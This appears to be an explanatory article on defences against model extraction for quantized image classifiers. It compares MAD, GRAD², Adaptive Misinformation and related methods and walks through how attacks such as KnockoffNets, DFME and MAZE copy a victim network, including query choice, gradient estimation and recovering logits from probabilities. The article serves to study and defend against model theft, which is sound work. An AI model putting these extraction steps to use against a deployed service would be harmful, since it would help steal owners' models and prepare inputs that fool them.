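# Defences against model extraction on quantized neural networks, compared by inference cost, auxiliary models, output perturbation and training

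## Model extraction, quantized networks and the four points of comparison

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means copying a neural network by using its outputs. An attacker sends inputs to the network, records the outputs and trains a new network on them. The attacker doesn't need access to the original's code, training data or weights (the numbers it learned in training). For example, a firm may spend years collecting labelled photographs for an image classifier, then sell predictions through an API, an interface that lets customers submit pictures and get results. Any customer can then try to copy the classifier. Researchers call the deployed network the victim and the copy the stolen model. The harm is partly commercial, but an attacker can also use the stolen model to work out in private which doctored inputs will fool the victim.

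Most defences for image classifiers alter the victim model's outputs to make them less useful for training a copy. Six such defences, published between 2019 and 2025, are MAD, GRAD², Adaptive Misinformation, Reverse Sigmoid, Deception and DivQAT. They differ in the computing resources they need, which matters most on phones, cameras and other small devices, where networks usually run in low-precision arithmetic to save memory and power. A defence that doubles the computation per prediction may be tolerable in a data centre but impractical on a smart doorbell.

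*DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) compares the six defences on four points: whether the defence slows down inference (running a trained network on a new input), whether it needs a second network, how much it distorts the answers, and whether the protection is part of training. Nearly all the measurements behind that comparison come from image classifiers that return probabilities through an API, so they are weak evidence about networks that return text or only a label.

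### How extraction works

The procedure has three steps, which Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, set out in a form that fits all the attacks below. The attacker chooses a set of queries, here images. The attacker then sends each image to the victim and writes down the output probabilities, the list with one number per class that a classifier returns. Finally the attacker trains a network of their own on these pairs of images and probabilities, usually by minimising the cross-entropy

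L = −Σ yᵢ log aᵢ

where yᵢ is the victim's probability for class i and aᵢ the stolen model's. For a given image this sum is smallest when the two lists agree, so training pushes the copy towards the victim's answers, mistakes included.

An attacker records probabilities because they reveal more than the top class alone. Suppose the victim receives a photograph of a cat and returns 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. From the label, the attacker would learn only that the victim classified the photograph as a cat. The full list also shows that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a truck. With thousands of these lists, the attacker can work out how the victim arranges its classes.

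The classic demonstration comes from distillation, the legitimate practice of training a small network on the outputs of a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test images. When they also trained it to match the probabilities of a larger network, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. They then removed every 3 from the images used for the transfer. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they raised a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities the larger network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

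An attacker works under worse conditions than Hinton and colleagues, who had the true labels and softened the large network's probabilities before the transfer, which brings out the small values. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested a situation closer to a real attack. They stole a classifier of 256 kinds of object and limited what the victim returned. With labels alone, the stolen model reached between 0.76 and 0.84 times the accuracy it had with full probabilities. It reached 0.91 times with the two highest probabilities, 0.96 with the five highest, and 0.99 with full lists rounded to two decimals. So probabilities help the attacker, even when coarsely rounded, but an attacker who ignores them (a label-only attack) still keeps most of the accuracy. The size of the advantage also depends on the network and the task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label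 Training in Neural Networks* (2024) reports higher accuracy from probabilities in small networks, with a larger gain on data that are harder to classify.

### KnockoffNets, DFME and MAZE

Khaled and colleagues tested their defences against three attacks, which differ mainly in where the query images come from.

KnockoffNets, the attack in *Knockoff Nets*, queries the victim with publicly available pictures. The basic version draws them at random from a large collection, while an adaptive version sends more of the kinds that have been informative so far. Orekondy and colleagues attacked four classifiers with 60,000 queries each, using two general photograph collections. Each collection included a little over 40% of the classes of one victim, which sorted everyday objects into 256 kinds, and 15% or less of the classes of the other three. The copies made with random queries reached 0.81 to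 0.96 times their victims' accuracy. One victim distinguished 200 bird species with 76.5% accuracy, and a copy reached 68.0% even though only about 1% of those species had a matching category in the general photographs. The team also copied a commercial face-analysis service for about $30 in queries and got 0.76 to 0.82 times its performance.

The choice of query pictures still matters. Those collections were large and varied, and the stolen models started from weights already trained on a million photographs. Accuracy falls quickly with narrower query sets. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a victim trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The victim's accuracy was 95.5%. Queries from CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy, while pictures of house numbers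 gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits 37.2%. The victim's task also matters, since random noise alone was enough to make a copy of a house-number classifier with over 84% accuracy.

In the DivQAT tests, KnockoffNets had 50,000 queries. The attacker used CIFAR-100 images against victims trained on CIFAR-10, and vice versa, to represent an attacker who knows roughly what the victim's training data look like. Against victims trained on house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), the attacker used CIFAR-10 images, which resemble neither. KnockoffNets is old by the standards of the field, but *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it as one of its two test attacks.

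DFME and MAZE don't need a collection of images. Truong and colleagues introduced DFME in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, and Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) introduced MAZE in *MAZE* at about the same time. In both attacks, the attacker trains two networks against each other, a generator and a copy of the victim. The generator turns random numbers into images and is rewarded for images on which the victim and the copy disagree. The copy trains on those same images to remove the disagreement. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new images on which the two differ, so the images (which need not look like anything) concentrate on what the copy has yet to learn.

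To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker could calculate this slope with ordinary calculus if the victim's internals were visible, but they are hidden, so both attacks estimate it by experiment. They send an image, send it again with a tiny nudge in a random direction, and divide the change in disagreement by the size of the nudge. Using more directions gives a better estimate but takes more queries. With the settings in *MAZE*, one round on a batch of 128 images takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. Of every 16 queries, 11 go to estimating the generator's slope and only 5 to training the copy. DFME uses a single random direction, so about 71% of its queries train the copy directly.

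The estimate can be very rough as long as its direction is right. When Truong and colleagues reversed the direction at random half the time, the copy of the CIFAR-10 victim never exceeded 20% accuracy. This matters for any defence that alters probabilities, because a data-free attack uses them both to choose its images and to label them.

The two attacks also measure disagreement differently. MAZE uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Truong and colleagues found that its slope shrinks toward zero as the copy gets close to the victim. DFME adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. An API does not return logits, but they are easy to approximate from the probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant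 that is the same for all classes. Subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes this constant and leaves roughly the original logits, because a trained network's logits average close to zero. This correction raised the accuracy of DFME's copy of the CIFAR-10 victim from 73.2% to 88.1%.

Reaching that last figure, 0.92 times the victim's accuracy, took 20 million queries. Two million were enough to reach 0.99 times on house numbers. With MAZE, Kariyappa and colleagues reported 0.91 to 0.99 times across four data sets, using a query budget of 30 million. Other groups have had worse results with MAZE. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, their copy reached 45.6% accuracy, compared with the 89.85% that Kariyappa and colleagues had reported with their larger budget.

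In the DivQAT tests, the data-free attacks DFME and MAZE each had 20 million queries but did far worse on CIFAR-10 than in the papers that introduced them. Against an undefended full-precision victim, the DFME copy misclassified 42.82% of the test images and the MAZE copy 67.70%, compared with 20.56% for KnockoffNets, which used only 50,000 queries. DFME did beat KnockoffNets on house numbers and traffic signs. However, a defence that defeats MAZE on CIFAR-10 in these tests has stopped an attack that barely worked without the defence.

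When the victim model is offered as a paid service, the attacker pays for each query. At the prices that Orekondy and colleagues quoted in 2018, one to two dollars per thousand predictions, 50,000 queries cost $50 to $100 and 20 million cost $20,000 to $40,000. Truong and colleagues point out that there is no charge per query on a device that the attacker owns. Quantized networks tend to run on such devices.

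### Rounding a network to 8 bits

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. Training normally stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Quantization stores the weights and activations (the intermediate values the network computes from each input) at lower precision, most often as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. 8-bit weights take up a quarter of the memory, and integer arithmetic is also faster on many chips. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) reports a speed-up of up to 16 times over 32-bit arithmetic for the most computationally intensive operations on one generation of NVIDIA processors.

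In the symmetric scheme that Wu and colleagues recommend for weights, the integers run from −127 to 127. Suppose the largest weight in a layer, ignoring signs, is 0.50. The scale is then 127 / 0.50 = 254. Multiplying a weight of 0.30 by the scale gives 76.2, which rounds to 76, the integer the device stores. Dividing by the scale to recover the weight gives 76 / 254 ≈ 0.2992, so rounding has shifted it by about 0.0008.

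If the same layer also contains a single outlier of 5.0, the scale drops to 25.4. The weight of 0.30 then becomes 7.62, which rounds to 8 and converts back to 0.315. The error is nineteen times larger than it was without the outlier.

Values not centred on zero, such as activations that are never negative, can use a more general form. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) gives it as r = S(q − Z), where q is the stored integer, r the real number it represents, S the step size and Z the integer that represents zero. The weight above fits this form with S = 1/254 and Z = 0.

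Engineers can quantize a network in two ways. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished network without training it further. Engineers run some sample data through the network to see how large the activations get, then choose the ranges accordingly. This is quick, and Jacob and colleagues found that it works well enough for large networks, but that small ones lose a good deal of accuracy. One cause is outliers. Another is that weight ranges can differ more than a hundredfold between parts of the same layer, so a scale that suits one part is much too coarse for another.

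Quantization-aware training (QAT) retrains the network while simulating the rounding. On each training example, the network computes its answer with rounded weights and activations, as it will on the device. The training step adjusts the unrounded weights, which stay in floating point so that small corrections can accumulate. Over many steps, training finds weights that keep the network accurate after rounding. QAT takes extra computation and training data, but the network's owner usually has both. It also lets the owner change what the network learns, which DivQAT does.

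Quantizing to 8 bits changes accuracy only slightly. Khaled and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the full-precision victim misclassified 16.37% of the test images, the PTQ version 16.69% and the QAT version 15.52%. The QAT version was presumably more accurate than the original because it had more training.

### Measuring the theft and the defence

All error figures are measured on the victim's test set, which consists of labelled images that the owner kept out of training. The victim's error is the percentage of these images that the victim misclassifies, and the stolen model's error is the percentage that the copy misclassifies. A defender wants to keep the victim's error low and raise the stolen model's error.

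The error gap is the stolen model's error minus the victim's. When KnockoffNets attacked the undefended QAT network on CIFAR-10, the victim's error was 15.52% and the stolen model's was 20.40%, a gap of 4.88 percentage points. The gap matters because a defence can raise the stolen model's error by making the victim worse. If the stolen model's error rises from 20% to 24% while the victim's rises from 15% to 19%, the gap is still 5 points, and the owner's honest customers get a less accurate model.

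Disagreement is the percentage of test images on which the victim and the copy give different top classes, whether or not either is right. A copy that made exactly the same mistakes as the victim would have zero disagreement. Two networks that each misclassify 15% of the images, with no overlap, have the same error but disagree on 30%. An attacker who wants to sell the copy cares mainly about its error, while one who wants to rehearse attacks on it needs low disagreement.

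None of these measures registers a change in the probabilities that leaves the top class where it was. For this the papers use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes that a defence makes to the output probabilities. Take the cat again, and let a defence turn (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) into (0.60, 0.30, 0.10):

|0.60 − 0.90| + |0.30 − 0.08| + |0.10 − 0.02| = 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.60

Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability taken from one class goes to others, and the L1 distance is twice the amount moved. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when all the probability moves to classes that previously had none.

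In the DivQAT tests, Khaled and colleagues chose settings for Reverse Sigmoid, Deception and DivQAT that kept the L1 distance below a budget of 0.6. They call this a reasonable value and regard anything above 1 as high. Their 2023 tests allowed a larger budget of 0.9 in the main comparison. In the example, the altered answer is still "cat", so the victim's error does not change, but a user who reads the confidence score would notice the difference. In 2023, Khaled and colleagues described a self-driving car that acts only when confidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the car would have acted on the original answer but not on the altered one.

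For a defence that alters finished outputs, the distance is between the same network's answers before and after the alteration. DivQAT changes the weights, so it has no unaltered answers to compare against. The DivQAT paper instead compares the network's answers with those of a separate network trained with ordinary QAT.

### The published table

In *DivQAT*, Khaled and colleagues compare the defences in a table of ticks and crosses. MAD and GRAD² use a simulated attacker to work out each change to the outputs. Adaptive Misinformation mixes in a second network's answers when an input looks unfamiliar. Reverse Sigmoid and Deception apply a fixed formula, and DivQAT changes the training. An auxiliary model, in the second column, is any network that the defence needs besides the victim. "Perturbation" is the distortion of the output probabilities.

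| Defence | Fast inference | No auxiliary model | Low perturbation | Integrated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| GRAD² | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Adaptive Misinformation | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Reverse Sigmoid | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Deception | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| DivQAT | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The table gives no numerical cut-offs for "fast" or "low", and it has no column for how well a defence protects.

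The 2023 paper that introduced Deception contained an earlier version of this table, with five defences and only the first three columns. Deception was the only defence with a tick in all three. The "Integrated in training" column appeared two years later along with DivQAT, the only one of the six defences that satisfies it. Deception and DivQAT have identical marks in the three older columns, so they differ only in the new one.

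## MAD and GRAD²: perturbations computed from a simulated attacker

The attacker uses the defender's output probabilities in every training step, so changing them changes how the attacker's network learns. MAD and GRAD² both exploit this. Before returning an answer, the defender calculates how it would affect a surrogate, a network that stands in for the attacker's unknown one, and adjusts the probabilities to disrupt the attacker's training.

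### How output probabilities steer the copy

The attacker trains the copy by minimising the cross-entropy L = −Σ yᵢ log aᵢ between the victim's probabilities yᵢ and the copy's aᵢ. Each training step moves the copy's weights in the direction that reduces L fastest. The victim's probabilities don't depend on the copy's weights, so they act as constants when the attacker differentiates L:

update = Σ yᵢ ∇ log aᵢ = yᵀG

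Here ∇ log aᵢ is the direction in weight space that raises the copy's log-probability for class i fastest. The Jacobian matrix G lists these directions, with one row per class and one column per weight. The update is therefore a mixture of the rows of G, in proportions set by the victim's answer. The defender controls these proportions but can't see G.

Take a copy with only two weights, early in training, that gives cat, dog and truck a probability of one third each. Suppose the three rows of G are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The answer (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for the cat photograph then produces the update

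0.90 × (2, 0) + 0.08 × (−1, 1) + 0.02 × (−1, −1) = (1.70, 0.06)

If the defender returns (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) instead, the update becomes (0.80, 0.20). It points 12 degrees away from the original and is less than half as long, although the top class is still "cat".

### MAD: turning the update away

MAD stands for Maximizing Angular Deviation. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed it a year after they had introduced the KnockoffNets attack. The defender looks for altered probabilities ỹ that turn the update as far as possible from its true direction:

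maximise ‖ ỹᵀG/‖ỹᵀG‖ − yᵀG/‖yᵀG‖ ‖²

Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction. The squared distance between the two normalized updates is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so it runs from 0 when they point the same way to 4 when they point in opposite directions. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and their L1 distance from the model's original ones must stay within a budget ε.

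This is awkward to solve by the usual method of climbing the slope. The unaltered answer is the lowest point of the objective, which rises in every direction from there, so the result depends heavily on where the climb starts. Orekondy and colleagues use a shortcut. They try each of the K completely certain answers (100% cat, 100% dog and so on) and pick the one, y*, whose update deviates most. They then move from the true answer towards y* in a straight line until the budget runs out:

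ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α = min(ε/‖y − y*‖₁, 1)

The published pseudocode has "max" in place of "min", which would overshoot the budget.

The shortcut doesn't always find the best answer. It compares classes at 100% and ignores the budget, so it can choose a class that is best only if the output moves all the way there. In the two-weight example, "100% truck" gives an update 137 degrees from the true one and "100% dog" gives 133, so MAD moves the output towards truck. With a budget of 0.4, it returns about (0.716, 0.064, 0.220), which turns the update by 9.8 degrees. Moving towards dog with the same budget would have turned it by 11.3 degrees.

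MAD's extra inference time comes from computing G. A backward pass, the calculation that traces an output back to every weight, yields one row of G, so a classifier with K classes needs K backward passes through the surrogate for every query. This is tolerable for 10 classes, where the average time per query was under 10 milliseconds, but not for hundreds, since the average rose to over 800 milliseconds with 256 classes.

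Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD on six image classifiers against four attacks with 50,000 queries each. KnockoffNets was the strongest attack on all six. On handwritten digits, MAD reduced the accuracy of the KnockoffNets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the victim lost less than one percentage point. On 200 bird species, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim lost two points. But MAD had to change the probabilities substantially. Reducing the digit copy's accuracy below 80% took an L1 distance of 0.95, which moves almost half of the probability to other classes.

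One experiment on CIFAR-10 measured how far the attacker's updates turn when the defender has the attacker's actual weights. With a budget just under 1, the average turn was 24.9 degrees. An update turned that far still has about 90% of its length in the original direction, so the copy keeps learning, but more slowly. At the maximum budget of 2, the average turn was 114.7 degrees, enough to make the copy worse with training. When the defender had to rely on a surrogate, the average turn at the maximum budget was 76.5 degrees.

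A variant called MAD-argmax adds the rule that the top class must not change. The victim then loses no accuracy, but a label-only attack can produce a copy as accurate as one stolen from an undefended model. Ordinary MAD sometimes returns a wrong top class, and in the CIFAR-10 test it still lowered the accuracy of a label-only attacker's copy by 9 points.

### GRAD²: pushing the update in a chosen direction

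Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, changed the objective. The defender picks a target direction z in weight space and pushes the attacker's update along it as hard as the budget allows. They call this gradient redirection, and GRAD² is the full defence they built on it. The problem is

maximise ỹᵀGz, subject to Σ ỹᵢ = 1, ỹᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The product Gz has one value for each of the K classes. A class has a high value if moving the surrogate's weights along z would quickly raise that class's log-probability. The objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear programme. The well-known general solvers for such problems would be too slow for an API, and with tens of thousands of classes the constraints for a single answer could take up more than 10 gigabytes.

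A much simpler procedure gives the same result. The defender sorts the classes by value, adds ε/2 to the probability of the most valuable class, and takes the same amount from the least valuable. If that class's probability reaches zero, the defender takes the rest from the next least valuable. The amount is ε/2 because the L1 distance includes both the probability added and the probability removed.

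Suppose the victim's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the values are (−1, 2, 0.5) and the budget is 0.4. The defender can move 0.2. The second class has the highest value and the first the lowest, so the answer becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The push along z was

0.7 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.25

and is now

0.5 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

With the same budget, MAD would move in a straight line towards "100% second class" and reach (0.525, 0.4, 0.075), for a push of 0.3125. This push is weaker because the move takes some of the probability from the third class, which has a positive value.

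With a budget of 0.6, the defender moves 0.3 of probability from the first class to the second and returns (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the second class becomes the top class. This happens once the budget exceeds 0.5, the first class's original lead. A budget of ε cannot overturn a lead larger than ε, because the top class loses at most ε/2 and its rival gains at most ε/2. Moderate budgets therefore do not change the top class in the victim's confident predictions, and the extra errors fall on images it already classified with low confidence.

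Mazeika and colleagues proved that the procedure always finds an optimal answer, in time proportional to K log K, the time needed for sorting. If an answer added probability to any class other than the most valuable one, moving that addition to the most valuable class would increase the push without changing the L1 distance, so the answer could not have been optimal. The same reasoning shows that the probability must come from the least valuable class first. Once that class is empty, removing it leaves a smaller problem of the same form, and the argument repeats. The guarantee holds for any G the defender supplies, but in practice G comes from the surrogate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best answer against the real attacker.

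GRAD² needs only Gz, so the defender avoids computing all of G, which would make the procedure as slow as MAD. For a surrogate with 100 classes and a million weights, Gz has 100 entries, while G has 100 million. Double backpropagation computes Gz directly. One backward pass gives the surrogate's update for an answer ỹ, and the dot product of that update with z gives the push as a single number. The push is linear in ỹ, so differentiating it with respect to ỹ gives Gz. This adds roughly the work of three forward passes (ordinary predictions), regardless of the number of classes. With 100 classes, GRAD² ran about four times as fast as MAD.

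The defender still has to choose z. A natural choice is the opposite of the true update, which is close to what MAD aims for. With that target, gradient redirection turned updates further than MAD did, even by MAD's own measure of angle. But the target differs from image to image, so the changes can cancel out over thousands of training steps. GRAD² instead uses a list of ones as z for every image, which pushes all the weights upwards by the same amount. That direction isn't especially harmful, but it is useless for learning the task, and its effects accumulate. Mazeika and colleagues found that this constant target defended substantially better than the opposite of the true update.

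In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues chose z so that the copy would learn to give a particular label to one secret image, which the attacker never sent as a query. An owner could later test a suspected copy on that image. The copies gave the chosen label an abnormally high probability, but in this experiment the defender could see the attacker's weights and update z after every training step.

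### Choosing the surrogate

Both defences need a surrogate whose weights respond to each class much as the attacker's do. The two teams reached opposite conclusions about how to achieve this. Orekondy and colleagues compared surrogates at several stages of training and found that an untrained network with random weights worked best. They conjectured that a network with a high loss gives stronger gradients. The defender can also set up an untrained surrogate once and use it from the first query.

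Mazeika and colleagues measured the transfer from surrogate to attacker directly. They computed altered answers on a surrogate, trained separate attacker networks, and checked how much more closely the attackers' updates pointed along z than they did when the answers were unaltered. Random surrogates transferred very poorly. Surrogates trained on the victim's own training data did better, and those trained on the attacker's queries did best. They suggest this may be why Orekondy and colleagues, who used the victim's data, saw no benefit from training the surrogate. Stopping the surrogate's training after 10 of 50 passes through the data, when it still resembled an attacker's network early in training, usually gave the best defence. GRAD² lost almost none of its effect when the attacker switched to a different type of network, so the surrogate did not need to share the attacker's architecture.

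Mazeika and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch and that the defender can train the surrogate on them before answering. A real API has to answer each image as it arrives, and the defender may not know which images come from an attacker and which from honest customers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an online service would have to keep retraining its surrogate, but they did not test this. Khaled and colleagues object that the assumption also requires enough hardware for training wherever the victim model runs, which rules out most small devices.

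### GRAD²'s tests against MAD

Mazeika and colleagues compared the defences on three victim classifiers, trained for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 bird species (CUB200). The attacker used KnockoffNets with one of two query sets. The related set contained photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, in classes picked by hand to overlap with the victim's. It had about 184,000 photographs for CIFAR-10, 162,000 for CIFAR-100 and 30,000 for the birds. The less related set came from a different standard collection. For each combination, the team trained a victim, generated altered answers to all the queries at various budgets, and trained a new copy on those answers.

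Each budget limited either the rise in the victim's error, to 1, 2 or 5 points, or the average L1 distance, to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The table gives the stolen model's error, in per cent, under the 1-point error limit and the 0.5 distance limit.

| Victim | Queries | Undefended | MAD, +1 point | GRAD², +1 point | MAD, L1 0.5 | GRAD², L1 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 9.0 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
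| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 35.5 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.5 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| Birds | ImageNet | 40.3 | 49.6 | 54.1 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| Birds | Caltech-256 | 41.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

GRAD² outperforms MAD in every row, though sometimes by very little. Its lead is clearest on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet queries. Without a defence, the victim's error was 6.0% and the copy's was 9.0%, a gap of 3 points. When each defence raised the victim's error by one point, MAD widened the gap to 5.6 points and GRAD² widened it to 9.4. The copy made under GRAD² still classified 83.6% of the test images correctly, which may well be good enough for an attacker who wants a working product.

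Small perturbation budgets gave little protection. At an L1 distance of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 copy's error under GRAD² was 9.5%, half a point higher than with no defence. GRAD² was also not always the best defence. When the CIFAR-10 victim could lose 5 points and the queries came from CIFAR-100, MAD raised the copy's error to 25.9% and GRAD² raised it to 22.4%. Adaptive Misinformation, another baseline, beat both on the bird images at several budgets.

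GRAD² had an advantage in this comparison because its surrogate was trained on the same queries that the attacker was about to send, while MAD used its usual random surrogate. Part of the difference therefore comes from information that a defender would rarely have in advance. The repository *model stealing defenses* includes the altered answers and trained networks, about 60 gigabytes in total, for replicating the results.

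Khaled and colleagues tested both defences again in 2023, with different attacker networks and a looser L1 limit of 0.9. When the defences added one percentage point to the victim's error, the stolen model's error on CIFAR-10 was 21.54% with MAD and 21.56% with GRAD², and on CIFAR-100 it was 60.27% and 60.77%. GRAD² was ahead on the bird victim, by 82.04% to 77.11%. Of the remaining two victims, GRAD² was ahead on one by 43.73% to 40.42%, and MAD on the other by 14.84% to 11.15%. The column headings label these as house numbers and traffic signs respectively, but they are probably swapped. The paper's text says Deception multiplied the stolen model's error on house numbers by up to 3.3, which would raise the 30.92% undefended error in the column labelled as house numbers above 100%. GRAD²'s advantage over MAD looks much less secure in these tests, at least on the two CIFAR victims.

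### Running them beside a quantized victim

MAD and GRAD² can be used with a quantized victim because they calculate all their gradients on the surrogate, which can stay in floating point. From the victim they need only output probabilities, which an 8-bit network provides as readily as a 32-bit one. A backward pass through an integer network would give nothing useful, because rounding produces a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

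Khaled and colleagues nevertheless state in *DivQAT* that most earlier defences do not apply to quantized models, and they leave MAD and GRAD² out of their quantized tests. Their reasons are the delay per query and the resources that a second network requires. These are good reasons on a camera or a phone. A 32-bit surrogate with the victim's architecture would need four times as much memory for its weights as the 8-bit victim, plus memory for the intermediate values used in a backward pass. These constraints matter much less when a company quantizes a network to save money and serves it from a data centre, where the surrogate can run on a separate machine.

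*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to reduce this burden. It adapts the idea to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments. Like the earlier methods, it computes a value for each option from a surrogate and a target direction, but it needs no backward pass at query time. It stores two versions of the surrogate, one with its weights shifted slightly along the target direction, and runs both. The difference between the two log-probabilities for an option, divided by the size of the shift, approximates the option's value.

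The same calculation would work for GRAD² because its target never changes. The defender would keep a second copy of the surrogate with the same tiny amount added to every weight, and each query would take two extra forward passes, which small devices handle far better than backward passes. The surrogate would still have to run at higher precision than the victim, because 8-bit rounding would erase most of such a small shift.

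## Adaptive Misinformation: false answers to unfamiliar queries

MAD and GRAD² can alter any answer, since the defender doesn't know which queries come from an attacker. Adaptive Misinformation is designed to pick out the attacker's queries. Most attackers lack data like the victim's and send whatever pictures they can get, and the victim tends to be less confident about these. The defence returns the victim's own answer when the victim is confident and a false one when it isn't.

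Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, based the defence on measurements of a CIFAR-10 classifier's highest output probability for each input. They compared ordinary test images with queries from two attacks, KnockoffNets using CIFAR-100 images and Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), an older attack that starts with a few genuine images and makes more by slightly changing their pixels. The highest probability was mostly high for the test images and lower for both sets of attack queries. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution queries.

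### Detecting a query and answering it falsely

The detector is a single threshold τ. If the victim's highest probability, y_max, is above τ, the defence treats the query as familiar. Otherwise, it treats the query as an attacker's.

Neural networks are often confident about images unlike anything in their training data, so the threshold alone misses many attack queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore train the victim with outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The owner collects a second set of images that have nothing to do with the task and adds a term to the training loss:

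loss = average of −log f_y(x) over training images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x′) over outliers

Here f_k is the victim's probability for class k, y is the correct class, x′ is an outlier and K is the number of classes. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term is smallest when the victim gives every class the same probability. With three classes, the second term is 1.10 for an even split on an outlier and 2.18 for the confident answer (0.90, 0.08, 0.02).

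Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and trained an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier for 10 more passes, using a large set of web images as outliers. They tested it on eight other kinds of unfamiliar image. Before outlier exposure, the detector wrongly flagged 34.9% of ordinary test images when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Afterwards it wrongly flagged 9.5%, and the classifier's error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Because this step changes how the owner trains the victim, the published table's cross for Adaptive Misinformation under "Integrated in training" is open to dispute.

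The false answers come from a second network, the misinformation network f̂. The owner trains it on the victim's training data with a reverse cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log(1 − f̂_y(x))

The loss is 2.30 when f̂ gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, and 0.01 when it gives a probability of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probability of the correct class towards zero, but the loss doesn't constrain how the rest is split among the other classes.

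A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, blends the two outputs:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν, which controls how abrupt the change is, to 1,000. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a customer sends the cat photograph, for which the victim's answer is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The exponent is 1,000 × (0.90 − 0.7) = 200, so α is about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the customer gets the victim's answer unchanged.

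Now suppose an attacker sends a picture of a fox, and the victim returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The exponent is −200 and α is practically 1. If the misinformation network's output is (0.02, 0.18, 0.80), the attacker receives this output and trains the copy to label foxes as trucks. The L1 distance between the two outputs is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.60 = 1.20. The outputs blend noticeably only within about 0.005 of the threshold, so in practice the sigmoid acts as an on-off switch. *Deception* reuses the sigmoid for a different purpose.

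The owner adjusts the defence by changing τ. Under Kariyappa and Qureshi's formula, a higher τ requires more confidence, so the defence flags more queries from both attackers and honest users. They write the opposite, that lowering τ catches more attack queries.

### The original experiments

Kariyappa and Qureshi defended four classifiers, for handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17). The KnockoffNets attacker had 50,000 queries. It queried the digit classifier with handwritten letters, the clothing classifier with handwritten characters, the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images, and the flower classifier with ImageNet photographs. The copies had the same architecture as the originals, which helps the attacker.

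The best-known result is on Flowers-17, where random guessing among the 17 flowers would be about 6% accurate. With each defence set so that the victim was about 91% accurate, the stolen model reached 63.6% accuracy under MAD and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. But the undefended victim was 98.2% accurate, so both defences had raised its error from 1.8% to about 9%. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report settings at which the stolen model lost up to 40% of its accuracy and the victim lost less than 0.5%.

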